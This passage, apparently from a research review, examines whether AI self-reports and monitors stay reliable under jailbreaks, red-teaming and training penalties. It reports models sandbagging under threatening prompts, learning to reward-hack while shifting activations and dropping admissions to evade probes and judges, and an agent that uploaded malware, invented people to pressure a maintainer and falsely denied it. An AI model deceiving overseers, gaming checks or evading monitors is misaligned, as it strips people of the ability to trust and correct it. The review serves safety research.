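The models' instructions also affected their self-reports. The researchers told five models to act as a gullible, insecure assistant that was quick to assume it might be mistaken, but did not say who had written the replies. The gap on the question about intention vanished on four of the models and shrank from 10 points to 3 on Gemma 3 12B, measured over all 1,085 requests. Even with these instructions, the Qwen models denied tampering every time or nearly every time. Also asking for a confidence rating is not a dependable remedy, because attacks can shift that rating too.

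### What the models were recognising

A model might disown a compromised reply because it can tell that someone else wrote the opening. Or it might reread the reply, see that it is harmful, and say it can't have meant it. Any outside reader could draw the same conclusion from the text, so this would not be privileged access.

To separate these explanations, Nguyen and colleagues forced five models to begin their replies with harmless text on an unrelated subject, such as photosynthesis, matched in length to the harmful prefill. The two Qwen models in this test claimed these replies about as often as their ordinary ones, which suggests that they had been reacting to harmful content. Both Gemma models disowned the harmless insertions at least as readily as the harmful ones. They may have noticed that the text was out of place, but a reader would notice that too, because the text doesn't address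 the question.

The models' stated reasons also pointed to safety training. About half of Llama's rejections cited a policy, and about half of Gemma's gave a failure of its safety protocols as the cause. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested whether recognition depends on the internal mechanism behind refusal. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations that tends to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model altered so that it can no longer produce this pattern mostly stops refusing.

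Removing the refusal direction from six models brought the recognition gap to within 6 points of zero in all of them. In Qwen3 14B, the gap fell by 73.9 points. The gap narrowed in four models because they claimed more of the compromised replies, and in the other two mainly because they claimed fewer of their ordinary replies.

Some of this effect may simply reflect the altered models' greater compliance with harmful requests, which would have made many of their ordinary replies harmful too. If the prefill no longer changed what a model would say, the model had less to recognise, and similar answers in both cases would be appropriate.

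As a comparison, the researchers also removed random directions from five models. In Gemma 3 27B, this left the gap intact. In Qwen3 14B, removing a random direction closed the gap about as completely as removing the refusal direction. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed under either intervention. So at least in that model, self-reports can stop working after a change that has little to do with refusal and that ordinary tests of ability would not reveal.

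### Training models to recognise compromised replies

Nguyen and colleagues next trained nine of the models to claim their ordinary replies and disown the compromised ones. They used three training methods and tested the results on a benchmark left out of training. All three methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters.

Most of the improvement came from models claiming more of their ordinary replies. Llama 3.1 8B claimed 40% of these before training and between 71% and 80% afterwards. Its claim rate on compromised replies fell from 19% to between 4% and 16%, depending on the method. For an overseer, this mainly means fewer false alarms, though the best method also considerably reduces missed attacks.

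The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Llama's gap on that question was 12.7 points before training and at most 5.3 afterwards. Training seems to have taught the models how to answer one particular question rather than how to recognise interference in general, which should have helped with both questions.

Training also made most of the models easier to compromise. When the researchers repeated the prefill attack, its success rate rose by as much as 28.6 percentage points, in Gemma 3 27B. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose slightly, and only when a larger classifier judged the replies. The training had rewarded only the answer to the follow-up question, never the harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeded more often because a model uses the same parameters to read a compromised reply and to continue it. They recommend that a separate system screen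 outputs wherever harm is possible.

### A sign of harm that can outlast refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models have internal evidence of harm besides the signal that makes them refuse. If that signal were the only evidence, any attack that suppressed refusal would tend to suppress the model's report of harm too. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers compared activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the standard markers that follow it, just before the model replies.

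At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. After the markers, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations at the first point mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the second mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

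In the next experiment, which bears directly on self-reports, the researchers showed a model a request and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Reporting harm therefore required an agreeable-sounding answer, which separated the judgement of harm from the habit of refusing. When the researchers added the harm pattern to the activations for a harmless request, the model began to answer "Certainly". When they added the refusal pattern instead, it generally kept answering "No".

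The refusal pattern still had some influence. Subtracting it tended to make the model answer "Certainly" even when the request was harmless. If an attack that suppresses refusal has the same effect, it would bias a model towards answering yes to any question. An overseer would then be safer asking "Could this cause harm?" than "Is this safe?", because the bias would cause false alarms rather than hide real harm.

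Zhao and colleagues also used a simple probe to read the harm pattern without asking the model anything. They tested it on prompts that each model had failed to refuse. The probe classified 42% to 75% of the persuasive prompts as harmful, compared with 0% to 18% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe requests. It also caught at least 91% of prompts from an attack that adds optimised strings of text. The harm pattern therefore often remained when refusal failed, but some persuasive prompts made the request look harmless even in the model's internal state.

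In some of those cases, the sign may come back later. Chua and colleagues, who found that some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal and others the refusal signal, also measured both signals while Llama 3.1 8B was writing its reply. For two of the three families of attack, both signals were then about as strong as in ordinary harmful text, even where the prompt had suppressed one of them. By then the model was already complying, and the late refusal signal usually didn't stop it. The researchers measured each kind of reply at the point where it showed the signals most strongly, so the recovery may be less steady than it looks.

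This gives a report made after the fact an advantage. A model predicting whether it will refuse has only the request to go on, and the request may be what hides the harm. A model reviewing its finished reply can also use any signal that arose while it was writing. The overseer's question also matters. Answers to Nguyen and colleagues' question about intention seem to depend heavily on refusal, while answers to Zhao and colleagues' question about harm draw mainly on the sign that can survive an attack. Asking the same compromised models both questions would show whether the question about harm is more robust.

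Even a well-chosen question can't recover a harm signal that is absent. In the third family of attack that Chua and colleagues studied, the signal was absent from the prompt and stayed weak during the reply. When they trained Llama to refuse whenever it registered harm, the average success rate across four attacks fell from 43% to 9%, but for this family only from 35% to 29%. They did not test attackers who knew about the training and could target the harm signal.

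## What red-team findings say about real use

The attack studies above, like developers' red teams, measure how often models fail on inputs chosen because a model might fail on them. If a red team finds that a model's self-reports are wrong on 40% of its prompts, that figure doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because few users write such prompts. It doesn't measure the worst case either, because a team with more time or another method might find prompts on which the reports are always wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that optimizing for a failure can find cases too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping too early.

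### Reweighting by how often inputs occur

A red-team result is more informative when the developer knows how common each kind of input is in real use. The developer can then calculate the overall error rate in use by multiplying the error rate on each kind of input by its share of real requests and adding the results.

Suppose a red team tries 800 engineered prompts and 200 plain ones. The self-reports are wrong on 50% of the engineered prompts and 2% of the plain ones, so the overall error rate is 40.4%. If engineered prompts make up 0.1% of real requests, the error rate reweighted to match real use is 2.05%. If they make up 1%, it is 2.48%.

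The reweighted figure depends almost entirely on the 200 plain prompts, because the inputs that took most of the red team's effort get the least weight. The plain prompts produced only four errors, so their true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each kind of prompt, the red team's examples resemble real ones. A prompt that professionals refined for a week may be much more effective than what most attackers send. The team also needs to record every attempt, including the failures. No weighting can correct for a kind of prompt that nobody tried. Uesato and colleagues could reweight their searches because they knew how often each starting condition occurred, but a developer rarely knows this about prompts.

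### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Even a test with the right mix of inputs usually has far fewer queries than real use. Jones and colleagues try to account for this difference by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced the behaviour in testing may still have a small chance of doing so.

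They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, they find that roughly

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−b)

where C and b are constants. This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so they fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability Q of at least 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.8%. At these thresholds, −ln Q is about 8 and 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 13.5%, and one in 100,000 at least 37%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no query with a probability near either of these.

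The main experiments used model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 90,000 queries, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, a measure that takes little compute but misses other harmful replies. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

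The method also worked when no one was trying to cause harm. The researchers gave a model up to 100,000 job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for instance, to seek power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by 0.05 on average, though multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does.

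An overseer could apply the same method to self-reports by repeating both the behaviour and the report, then estimating how often they disagree on each query. This should work for boundary failures, whose error probabilities change gradually. Blind spots are harder to forecast, because queries outside them may have an error probability of zero, so testing those queries would not reveal the blind spot.

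A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), forecasts the chance that at least one of n new queries will have a risk above some threshold. If F is the share of queries at or below the threshold, this chance is 1 − Fⁿ. The study split 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests) into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. If an overseer estimates F only by counting evaluation queries, and none exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for any n. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by extending the trend.

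Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adjust their queries to the model, which would break this assumption. A forecast based on ordinary use can therefore estimate how often ordinary users will run into a rare failure, but it can't predict what a directed search will find.

### Optimized and hand-written prompts

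The effect of a search can vary greatly between models and tasks. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) tested whether prompts could make models sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test. Before answering, each model read a file about the test. The control version said that developers would remove some of the model's abilities if it scored low, while a hand-written version said they would do so if it scored high. An attacker model then rewrote the hand-written version for up to ten rounds to push scores down.

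| Model and task | Control | Hand-written | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science questions | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 82.9% | 87.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, coding | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coding | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

A developer who tried only the hand-written prompt would have concluded that these threats hardly affect the models. But the optimized scores don't reflect ordinary use, since few real documents threaten a model with the loss of its arithmetic ability. Some of the effect may also be obedience, because one optimized prompt ordered Haiku not to exceed 10% accuracy, whereas the hand-written one only described the consequences of a high score.

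Haiku's coding score barely changed, but this shows only that one short search failed. In a trial on 20 problems, the best prompt seemed to cut the score to 70%. Over all 164 problems, the score was the same as with the hand-written prompt. Even if Haiku's true accuracy never changed and the rounds were independent, there was about a one-in-three chance that at least one of ten rounds would score 70% or lower. When a red team runs many small trials and reports the most striking result, that result will often be due to chance.

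The optimized prompts also produced wrong self-reports. On science questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer, it almost always reasoned that it should give a wrong answer, but it submitted the right one 78% of the time. On coding problems, it planned to insert bugs but delivered correct code 63% of the time. A monitor that trusted the stated plans would have reported sabotage in many cases where none occurred.

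### What a single refusal can hide

Red teams can also underestimate a failure because they see only one reply. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, gave four small open models 100 harmful requests. None of the models' most probable replies was harmful. The researchers then explored up to two likely continuations at each of eight steps, for at most 256 openings per request. Another model judged which openings were harmful, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

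On average, harmful openings had a total probability of 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 21.1% for Mistral 7B. Eight steps cover only a few words, so an opening that looks harmful might not lead to useful instructions. But in a separate test with 100 sampled replies per prompt, prompts with a higher estimated probability tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

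Tests of refusal predictions have the same weakness. If a model predicts that it will refuse and the one sampled reply is a refusal, the prediction counts as correct, even if the model would comply one time in five.

Attacks can also change which model looks safest. Mistral had by far the highest probability of harmful openings on the original requests. But when Kapoor and colleagues rewrote the requests with 18 standard attack templates and took the worst result for each, Mistral averaged 78%, while both Qwen models averaged 91%. A developer who compared these models only under attack, or only on direct requests, could pick one that does worse on the other test.

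No single search found all the failures. Against Qwen 2.5 7B, a search guided by how harmful the replies looked succeeded in 33% of runs, and one guided by the hidden probabilities succeeded in 38%. At least one of the two succeeded in 52%. Kapoor and colleagues also cite work by Chouldechova and others showing that attack success rates vary with the assumed attacker, the judge and the number of tries, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

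### Test sets built against one model

Suppose two models each give wrong self-reports on 10% of prompts, and their errors are independent. A red team tests the first model and keeps only the prompts it got wrong. On this set, the first model is wrong 100% of the time and the second about 10%, although they are equally reliable. Test sets built this way overstate the error rate of the model they were built against.

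Rerunning the prompts would remove most of the first model's random errors, but not its consistent ones. The second model may have just as many consistent errors on prompts nobody has tried, so a fair comparison requires an equally thorough search against each model.

However, a developer may not need a comparison. Attackers also search for failures in whichever model is in use, so a set built against that model can be a reasonable guide to what they will find. It may understate the danger if attackers are more persistent than the red team.

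The bias would also be smaller if different models failed on the same prompts. Chaudhary reports that searches against different models converged on the same strategies, including threats of permanent loss and urgency. But the attacker was told to stress irreversible loss and make the stakes feel immediate, which could explain the similarity. Chaudhary also cautions that prompts optimized for one model may not transfer well to others.

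Similar caution applies to tests that developers build after an incident. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository during a hacking exercise that was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic, its developer, then simulated the situation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Because the scenario came from a failure by Mythos 5, it may overstate the gap. But Anthropic also built scenarios from other companies' incidents, and it describes Mythos 5 as the most willing of the models it tested to attack outsiders or leave its test environment.

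### A numerical test of the third premise

The third premise is that the cases oversight exists to catch come largely from searches. Whether this is true depends on how common engineered requests are and how much harm they do.

Suppose an AI receives a million requests, of which 999,000 are plain and 1,000 are engineered. Suppose also that its self-reports are wrong on 1% of the plain requests and 60% of the engineered ones, and that harm follows from one in 1,000 errors on plain requests and half of the errors on engineered ones. The plain requests then produce 9,990 wrong reports and about 10 cases of harm, while the engineered requests produce 600 wrong reports and 300 cases of harm. The engineered requests account for about 6% of the wrong reports and about 97% of the harm.

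These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the number of engineered requests:

| Engineered requests per million | Share of harm they cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 33 | 50% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

The premise therefore holds in this example if more than about 33 requests per million are engineered. Developers could look for such requests in their usage logs, but if they rely on the same monitor to find them, they will miss the ones that fooled it.

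The 97% is also due more to attackers' aims than to how often self-reports fail. An engineered request is 60 times as likely as a plain one to produce a wrong report, but a wrong report on an engineered request is 500 times as likely to lead to harm as one on a plain request. If self-reports were wrong on only 1% of engineered requests, those requests would still cause a third of the harm, though the total would fall from 310 cases to about 15.

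The overall error rate would barely reflect this, since it is 1.06% for the million requests and 1% for the plain requests alone. Ordinary tests seriously understate the problem only if each error is weighted by the harm it allows.

### Harmful actions that no attacker asked for

This calculation leaves out harm that occurs when a model searches for a harmful route by itself. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed such a case. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the open internet, some aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

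In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, though nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent also gave false accounts of what it had done. When a member of the public warned that its pull request (PR), a proposed code change, contained malware, the agent replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It then used a second account to support the denial. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes so that the second post would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to appear harmless (AISI technical report, reproduced in part in Willison 2026).

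The agent made these statements to outsiders, so they don't show what it would have told AISI if asked. AISI discovered the activity through unusual network traffic. The summary of the agent's reasoning was also incomplete. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the smaller model writing the summary appeared to refuse at one point, stating that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. It also means that the summary an overseer reads can break off where the reasoning is most worrying.

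The incident shows that oversight needs to catch some cases with no attacker behind them, but it isn't a sample of ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The figures imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) involved unsanctioned actions. That rate is hard to interpret even for this exercise, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

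The agent in this case was also searching. AISI describes it as continuing to look for a way through a difficult task, and one way was to get past a human reviewer with a false account of the code. The argument's second premise names attackers, red-teamers and training as the sources of selection, but an agent working on a hard task can also select for false reports if they help it finish.

AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic faced the same question when it reviewed four separate incidents, and it now regrets making strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the incident with the malicious upload, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the original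 had clearly done so for only about 1%. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether its actions might do real harm, the model said they might 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its answer would be private.

Such incidents seem to be rare in Anthropic's own testing and training. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the malicious upload, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated. Developers who used that monitor to count harmful actions would undercount those that a model had explained away.

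## What happens when training penalises what a monitor detects

During training, a developer can lower a model's score each time a monitor catches it misbehaving. Alarms usually become rarer as a result, which may mean that the model has stopped misbehaving or that it is misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

### From a penalty to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes several responses to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the developer lowers the score of every response the monitor flags, unflagged responses gain an advantage, regardless of why the monitor didn't flag them.

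A response can avoid the penalty because the model did the task properly, as the developer wants, or because it cheated in a way the monitor already misses. If the monitor is a probe, training can also change the activations that accompany cheating, so that the same text gets a lower score.

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of a model's cheating, and each update makes the missed kind 20% more common relative to the kind it catches. After 17 updates, the monitor misses more than half of the cheating, although the monitor itself hasn't changed. Training runs often last for hundreds of updates. Cheating dies out only if honest work becomes more common relative to both kinds of cheating, which depends on how much reward each receives.

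### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They gave it three tasks, each with a loophole that allowed reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the designer intended.

In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for passing a problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could replace the tests with its own. In the medical task, it earned a full point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested. In the biography task, the score combined accuracy, quality and detail, with double weight on detail, so inventing facts raised the score. The researchers trained each set-up ten times, changing mainly the order of the training examples. The model answered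 without writing out its reasoning first.

One kind of monitor was a probe trained on other examples of the same sort of misbehaviour, such as deception for the coding task. The other was a judge, a larger language model (Qwen3 235B) that rated each response for reward hacking from 0 to 10. On sample coding responses collected beforehand, the judge classified 86% correctly and caught 67% of the hacks, while the probe classified 76% correctly and caught 51%.

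In the coding task, a flagged response lost 3 points, as much as it could earn by passing the tests. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. After training with the judge, the model solved slightly more problems than before, and after training with the probe, it solved slightly fewer. Both results were well below what the same training achieved when the loophole was closed.

### How the models got past the monitors

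To find out how the probe failed, Wong and colleagues passed the trained model's responses through the original model and compared the probe's scores on the two models' activations. If both scores were low, the probe was missing something about the text. If only the trained model's score was low, training had changed the activations.

The models first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Their activations shifted later, once cheating had become dominant. The shift was mostly in the layer the probe read and a nearby earlier layer. It happened even though the penalty was only a number subtracted from the score and gave no direct information about the activations the probe relied on.

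A probe trained on the exact kind of cheating did much better. The researchers built one from the outputs of three unmonitored coding runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. No run turned to cheating, and the activations didn't shift. When they used the probe on seven runs with the examples in a different order, it still suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted by about as much as they had with the original probe. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed this change. (Some of the problems used to build the probe also appeared in training, which may have helped it.)

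A shift in activations can hide misbehaviour, but it can also remove false alarms. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of responses although the model never cheated. The activations gradually shifted until the false alarms almost stopped, so the probe became more accurate on that run.

The judge read only text, so the model could evade it only through what it wrote. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with the judge. The share that printed test results with reassuring labels rose from 5% to 21%. These features explain only a little of the evasion. Their correlations with the judge's mistakes were tiny, and the feature most strongly linked to missed cheating, opening directly with code, became less common under the judge.

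The change most relevant to self-reports was in the model's comments about its code. Without a monitor, 41.7% of cheating responses contained a comment such as an admission that the code was broken, inefficient or unfinished, compared with 5.6% with the judge. Such comments were also the most strongly linked to the judge catching the cheating, even though it was instructed not to treat comments as faithful descriptions. The category is loose and includes some harmless remarks about the code. Still, penalising cheating seems to have favoured cheating without an admission, even though nobody had asked the model for a report or graded one separately.

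### Why random errors did less damage

Wong and colleagues also trained against simulated monitors, which they made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels to give 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. Because the errors followed no pattern, the model couldn't learn to exploit them, in line with the earlier distinction between fixed and random errors. Training against the 70% and 90% monitors suppressed cheating and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as training against real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

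Part of the result for the 90% monitor has a simpler explanation, which is that honest attempts earned more than hacks on average. A successful hack earned 3.5 points but lost 3 of them nine times in ten, leaving 0.8 on average. The model solved about 35% of problems at the stage when cheating usually increased sharply, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, less 0.3 for false alarms, or about 1.25.

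The real judge caught only 67% of hacks. By the same calculation, before the model had learned any evasion, a hack was worth about 1.49 points and an honest attempt about 1.45, so cheating scored slightly higher. Under the probe, a hack was worth about 1.97 points and an honest attempt about 1.26. The real monitors were accurate largely because they raised few false alarms, which did little to discourage cheating.

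The 70% monitor is better evidence that the pattern of errors matters. Under it, a hack was worth 1.4 points and an honest attempt only 0.65, so on incentives alone it should have done worse than the judge. It did as well or better, which suggests that exploitable errors do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. But most runs trained against the real monitors ended in cheating, so a monitor could match one of them and still perform poorly.

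The calculation also shows how much accuracy a monitor with random errors needs. If the model solves a share s of problems honestly, and the penalty is w times the 3 points for passing, honesty pays better when the monitor's accuracy exceeds

1/2 + (1 − s)/(2w)

If the model can solve 35% of the problems (s) and the penalty (w) is 1, the monitor needs 82.5% accuracy to stop cheating from earning more reward than honest attempts. If the model could solve 60%, the monitor would need only 70% accuracy. If the solve rate stayed at 35% and the penalty were halved, cheating would earn more even with a perfect monitor. These thresholds are only a guide, because training reinforces the responses a model happens to produce and may not find the strategy that earns the most reward.

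### Judges that took no part in training

Checking a trained model with a second judge may not catch evasion. Wong and colleagues tried this on three runs trained against Qwen3 235B and found that responses that got past one language model tended to get past others too. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which had taken no part in training, dropped by 34%, 33% and 30%. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 12% to 48% for the 30% drop, but all three judges clearly got worse.

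Judges' accuracy before training also poorly predicted which would remain reliable during it. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each classified about 85% of the coding examples correctly, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly after training against GLM, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before giving its score improved Qwen but made GLM worse.

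### How hard to penalise

Under a weak penalty, the model learned to cheat without needing to evade the monitor, because cheating increased its reward even when the monitor caught it. Stronger penalties reduced cheating more, but when the monitor was a probe, they were also associated with larger shifts in activations. The penalty's share of the total reward had a correlation of −0.65 with cheating and a weaker correlation, 0.24 in magnitude, with the shifts.

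At its highest strength, a penalty proportional to the probe's score caused 40% of runs to break down. The model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote trivial or empty answers, which the probe didn't flag. These answers were incorrect but scored better than flagged incorrect answers, so training reinforced them. Wong and colleagues count this as a form of evasion, although the answers didn't resemble the cheating that the monitor was meant to prevent.

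A gentler option is screening, in which the developer discards flagged responses instead of penalising them, so the model doesn't learn from them. Screening with probes prevented the shift in activations, but the model still learned kinds of cheating that the probes missed. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Even when the researchers discarded every response that was truly a hack, the model still began to cheat in four of ten runs. Some of the remaining responses had replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and others had tried to replace the tests and failed. Neither kind counted as a hack, so training could reinforce the habit of replacing tests without ever rewarding a complete hack. A monitor can therefore classify every response correctly and still let the behaviour spread through cases just outside its definition of a hack.

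Fewer runs ended in cheating when the problems were easier, because honest attempts earned reward more often. On the standard problems, where the model's initial success rate was 20%, all of the unmonitored runs ended in cheating. On a set with an initial success rate of 49%, 60% of them did, and cheating began about 70 updates later on average.

The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheating, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and switched the probes from penalties to screening.

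| Task and monitor | Effect of the basic monitor | Change in cheating after redesign, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | None | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | None | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both redesigned monitors reduced cheating to the level of training without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The probe did this by flagging responses very readily, including 75% of the bad sample responses and 48% of the others. That would make it nearly useless to an overseer who had to investigate every alarm, but training still worked with many good responses thrown away.

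The biography judge almost eliminated cheating but didn't fully restore accuracy. With the judge, the reference text supported about 32% of the model's claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when training had no loophole. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, compared with 68% of those in its test set. For that probe, easier examples and screening made results slightly worse, so the design changes don't help in every case. All of these results come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers knew about in advance.

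### When the monitor reads zero

A developer usually can't see the true rate of cheating and has to rely on the monitor's score. Zhou and Tao (2026) show that this score may reveal little in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve short programming problems, with one test visible in the prompt and others hidden. The main way to cheat was to write code that passed only the visible test.

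Their main monitors measured how early the model settled on its answer. The researchers cut its reasoning short, had it answer four times from that point, and counted how many of those answers matched its final one. Settling early suggests that the model memorised the answer, since a memorised answer needs no working out. One monitor cut the reasoning once, a quarter of the way through, and the other combined five cuts. Training penalised responses that settled earlier than the average response to the same problem.

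The table gives the results of individual runs at the end of training, with 128 responses each. A response counts as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

| Monitor used in training | Median monitor score | Share of responses that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 98.4% |
| Five cuts, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% |
| Five cuts, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% |
| Five cuts, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% |
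| One cut, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% |
| One cut, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% |
| One cut, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% |

All six monitored runs had the same median score, yet three cheated on about nine in ten responses. Average scores didn't distinguish the cheating runs either. Among the runs with the single cut, the one that cheated most had the lowest average. In the cheating runs, the model learned to open with generic planning, which delayed its answer until after the part the monitor checked. In two of the three, all 128 responses opened in much the same way.

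The set-up made a zero score easy to reach. The penalty always favoured settling later than the other responses, and the rules required at least 200 characters of reasoning, which left room for padding. Three runs per monitor are too few to establish how often each outcome occurs, and the low-cheating runs might have turned to cheating after the study's 120 updates. But one pair of runs is enough to show the study's main point, that the same score can accompany very different behaviour.

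A probe in the same study failed because it read activations at a different position in training than in testing. It had passed an advance test reading them at the end of the code. During training, it read them after a fixed exchange that the software added to every response, in which the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully and the answer was always "Yes". There, the probe's score was about a billionth from the first recorded update, and all three runs ended with at least 95% cheating. A developer could mistake such low scores for good behaviour, but the runs provide no evidence about evasion because the probe never worked during training.

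Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a behavioural check that training doesn't use, such as their hidden tests. Similarly, if a model stops admitting faults during training, that is evidence of improvement only if an independent check also finds fewer faults.

### A penalty that did not lead to evasion

Training against a monitor doesn't always ruin it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B to reply less abusively to toxic online comments. For each of 10,000 comments, the original model wrote five replies, and a probe picked out the least and most toxic. They then used these two replies for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

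After training on pairs chosen by the probe, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe remained an excellent detector, with an AUROC of 0.977. Two probes not used in training averaged 0.938. When the researchers chose the pairs with an ordinary text classifier instead, toxicity fell slightly further, to 11%, but the average for those two probes was only 0.866. Training on the probe's choices therefore preserved the signal better than training on the classifier's.

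Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model kept the features the probe reads because it needed them to tell good replies from bad. Another possible explanation is that the original model wrote all the replies in the training pairs before training began, so later shifts in activations could not improve their scores. Training also could not generate new kinds of replies and reinforce those that fooled the probe, which was possible at every update for Wong and colleagues' models.

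A separate experiment included the probe's score directly in the training calculation, so training could adjust the model's activations specifically to lower it. Fine-tuning the model on toxic comments raised toxicity from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. The AUROC of the probes used in training was only slightly lower, at 0.942 to 0.958 instead of 0.974, and new probes trained afterwards did about as well as before. So training directly against a probe doesn't necessarily make a model much better at evading it, at least over one pass through 10,000 examples.

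This study is a tentative counterexample to the claim that penalties always lead to evasion. Each condition had a single run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 test comments, so each has a margin of error of about six to ten points. Toxicity is also visible in the text, unlike deception. Wehner and Fritz cite Cundy and Gleave, who found that training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up, and Gupta and Jenner, who found that attention-based probes resisted evasion. However, the models trained by Wong and colleagues evaded an attention-based probe.

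### Chain of thought as a self-report

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It counts as a self-report when it describes what the model is doing or why, even though the model writes it as part of its work rather than in reply to an overseer. Developers now rely on it heavily. A monitor that reads it can often spot cheating because the model has written down a plan to cheat.

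In 2025, Baker and colleagues tested what happens when training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, the visible evidence of cheating can disappear faster than the cheating itself. A model that once wrote that it would cheat may keep cheating but stop writing that it will. This is the clearest case of a penalty making a self-report less accurate.

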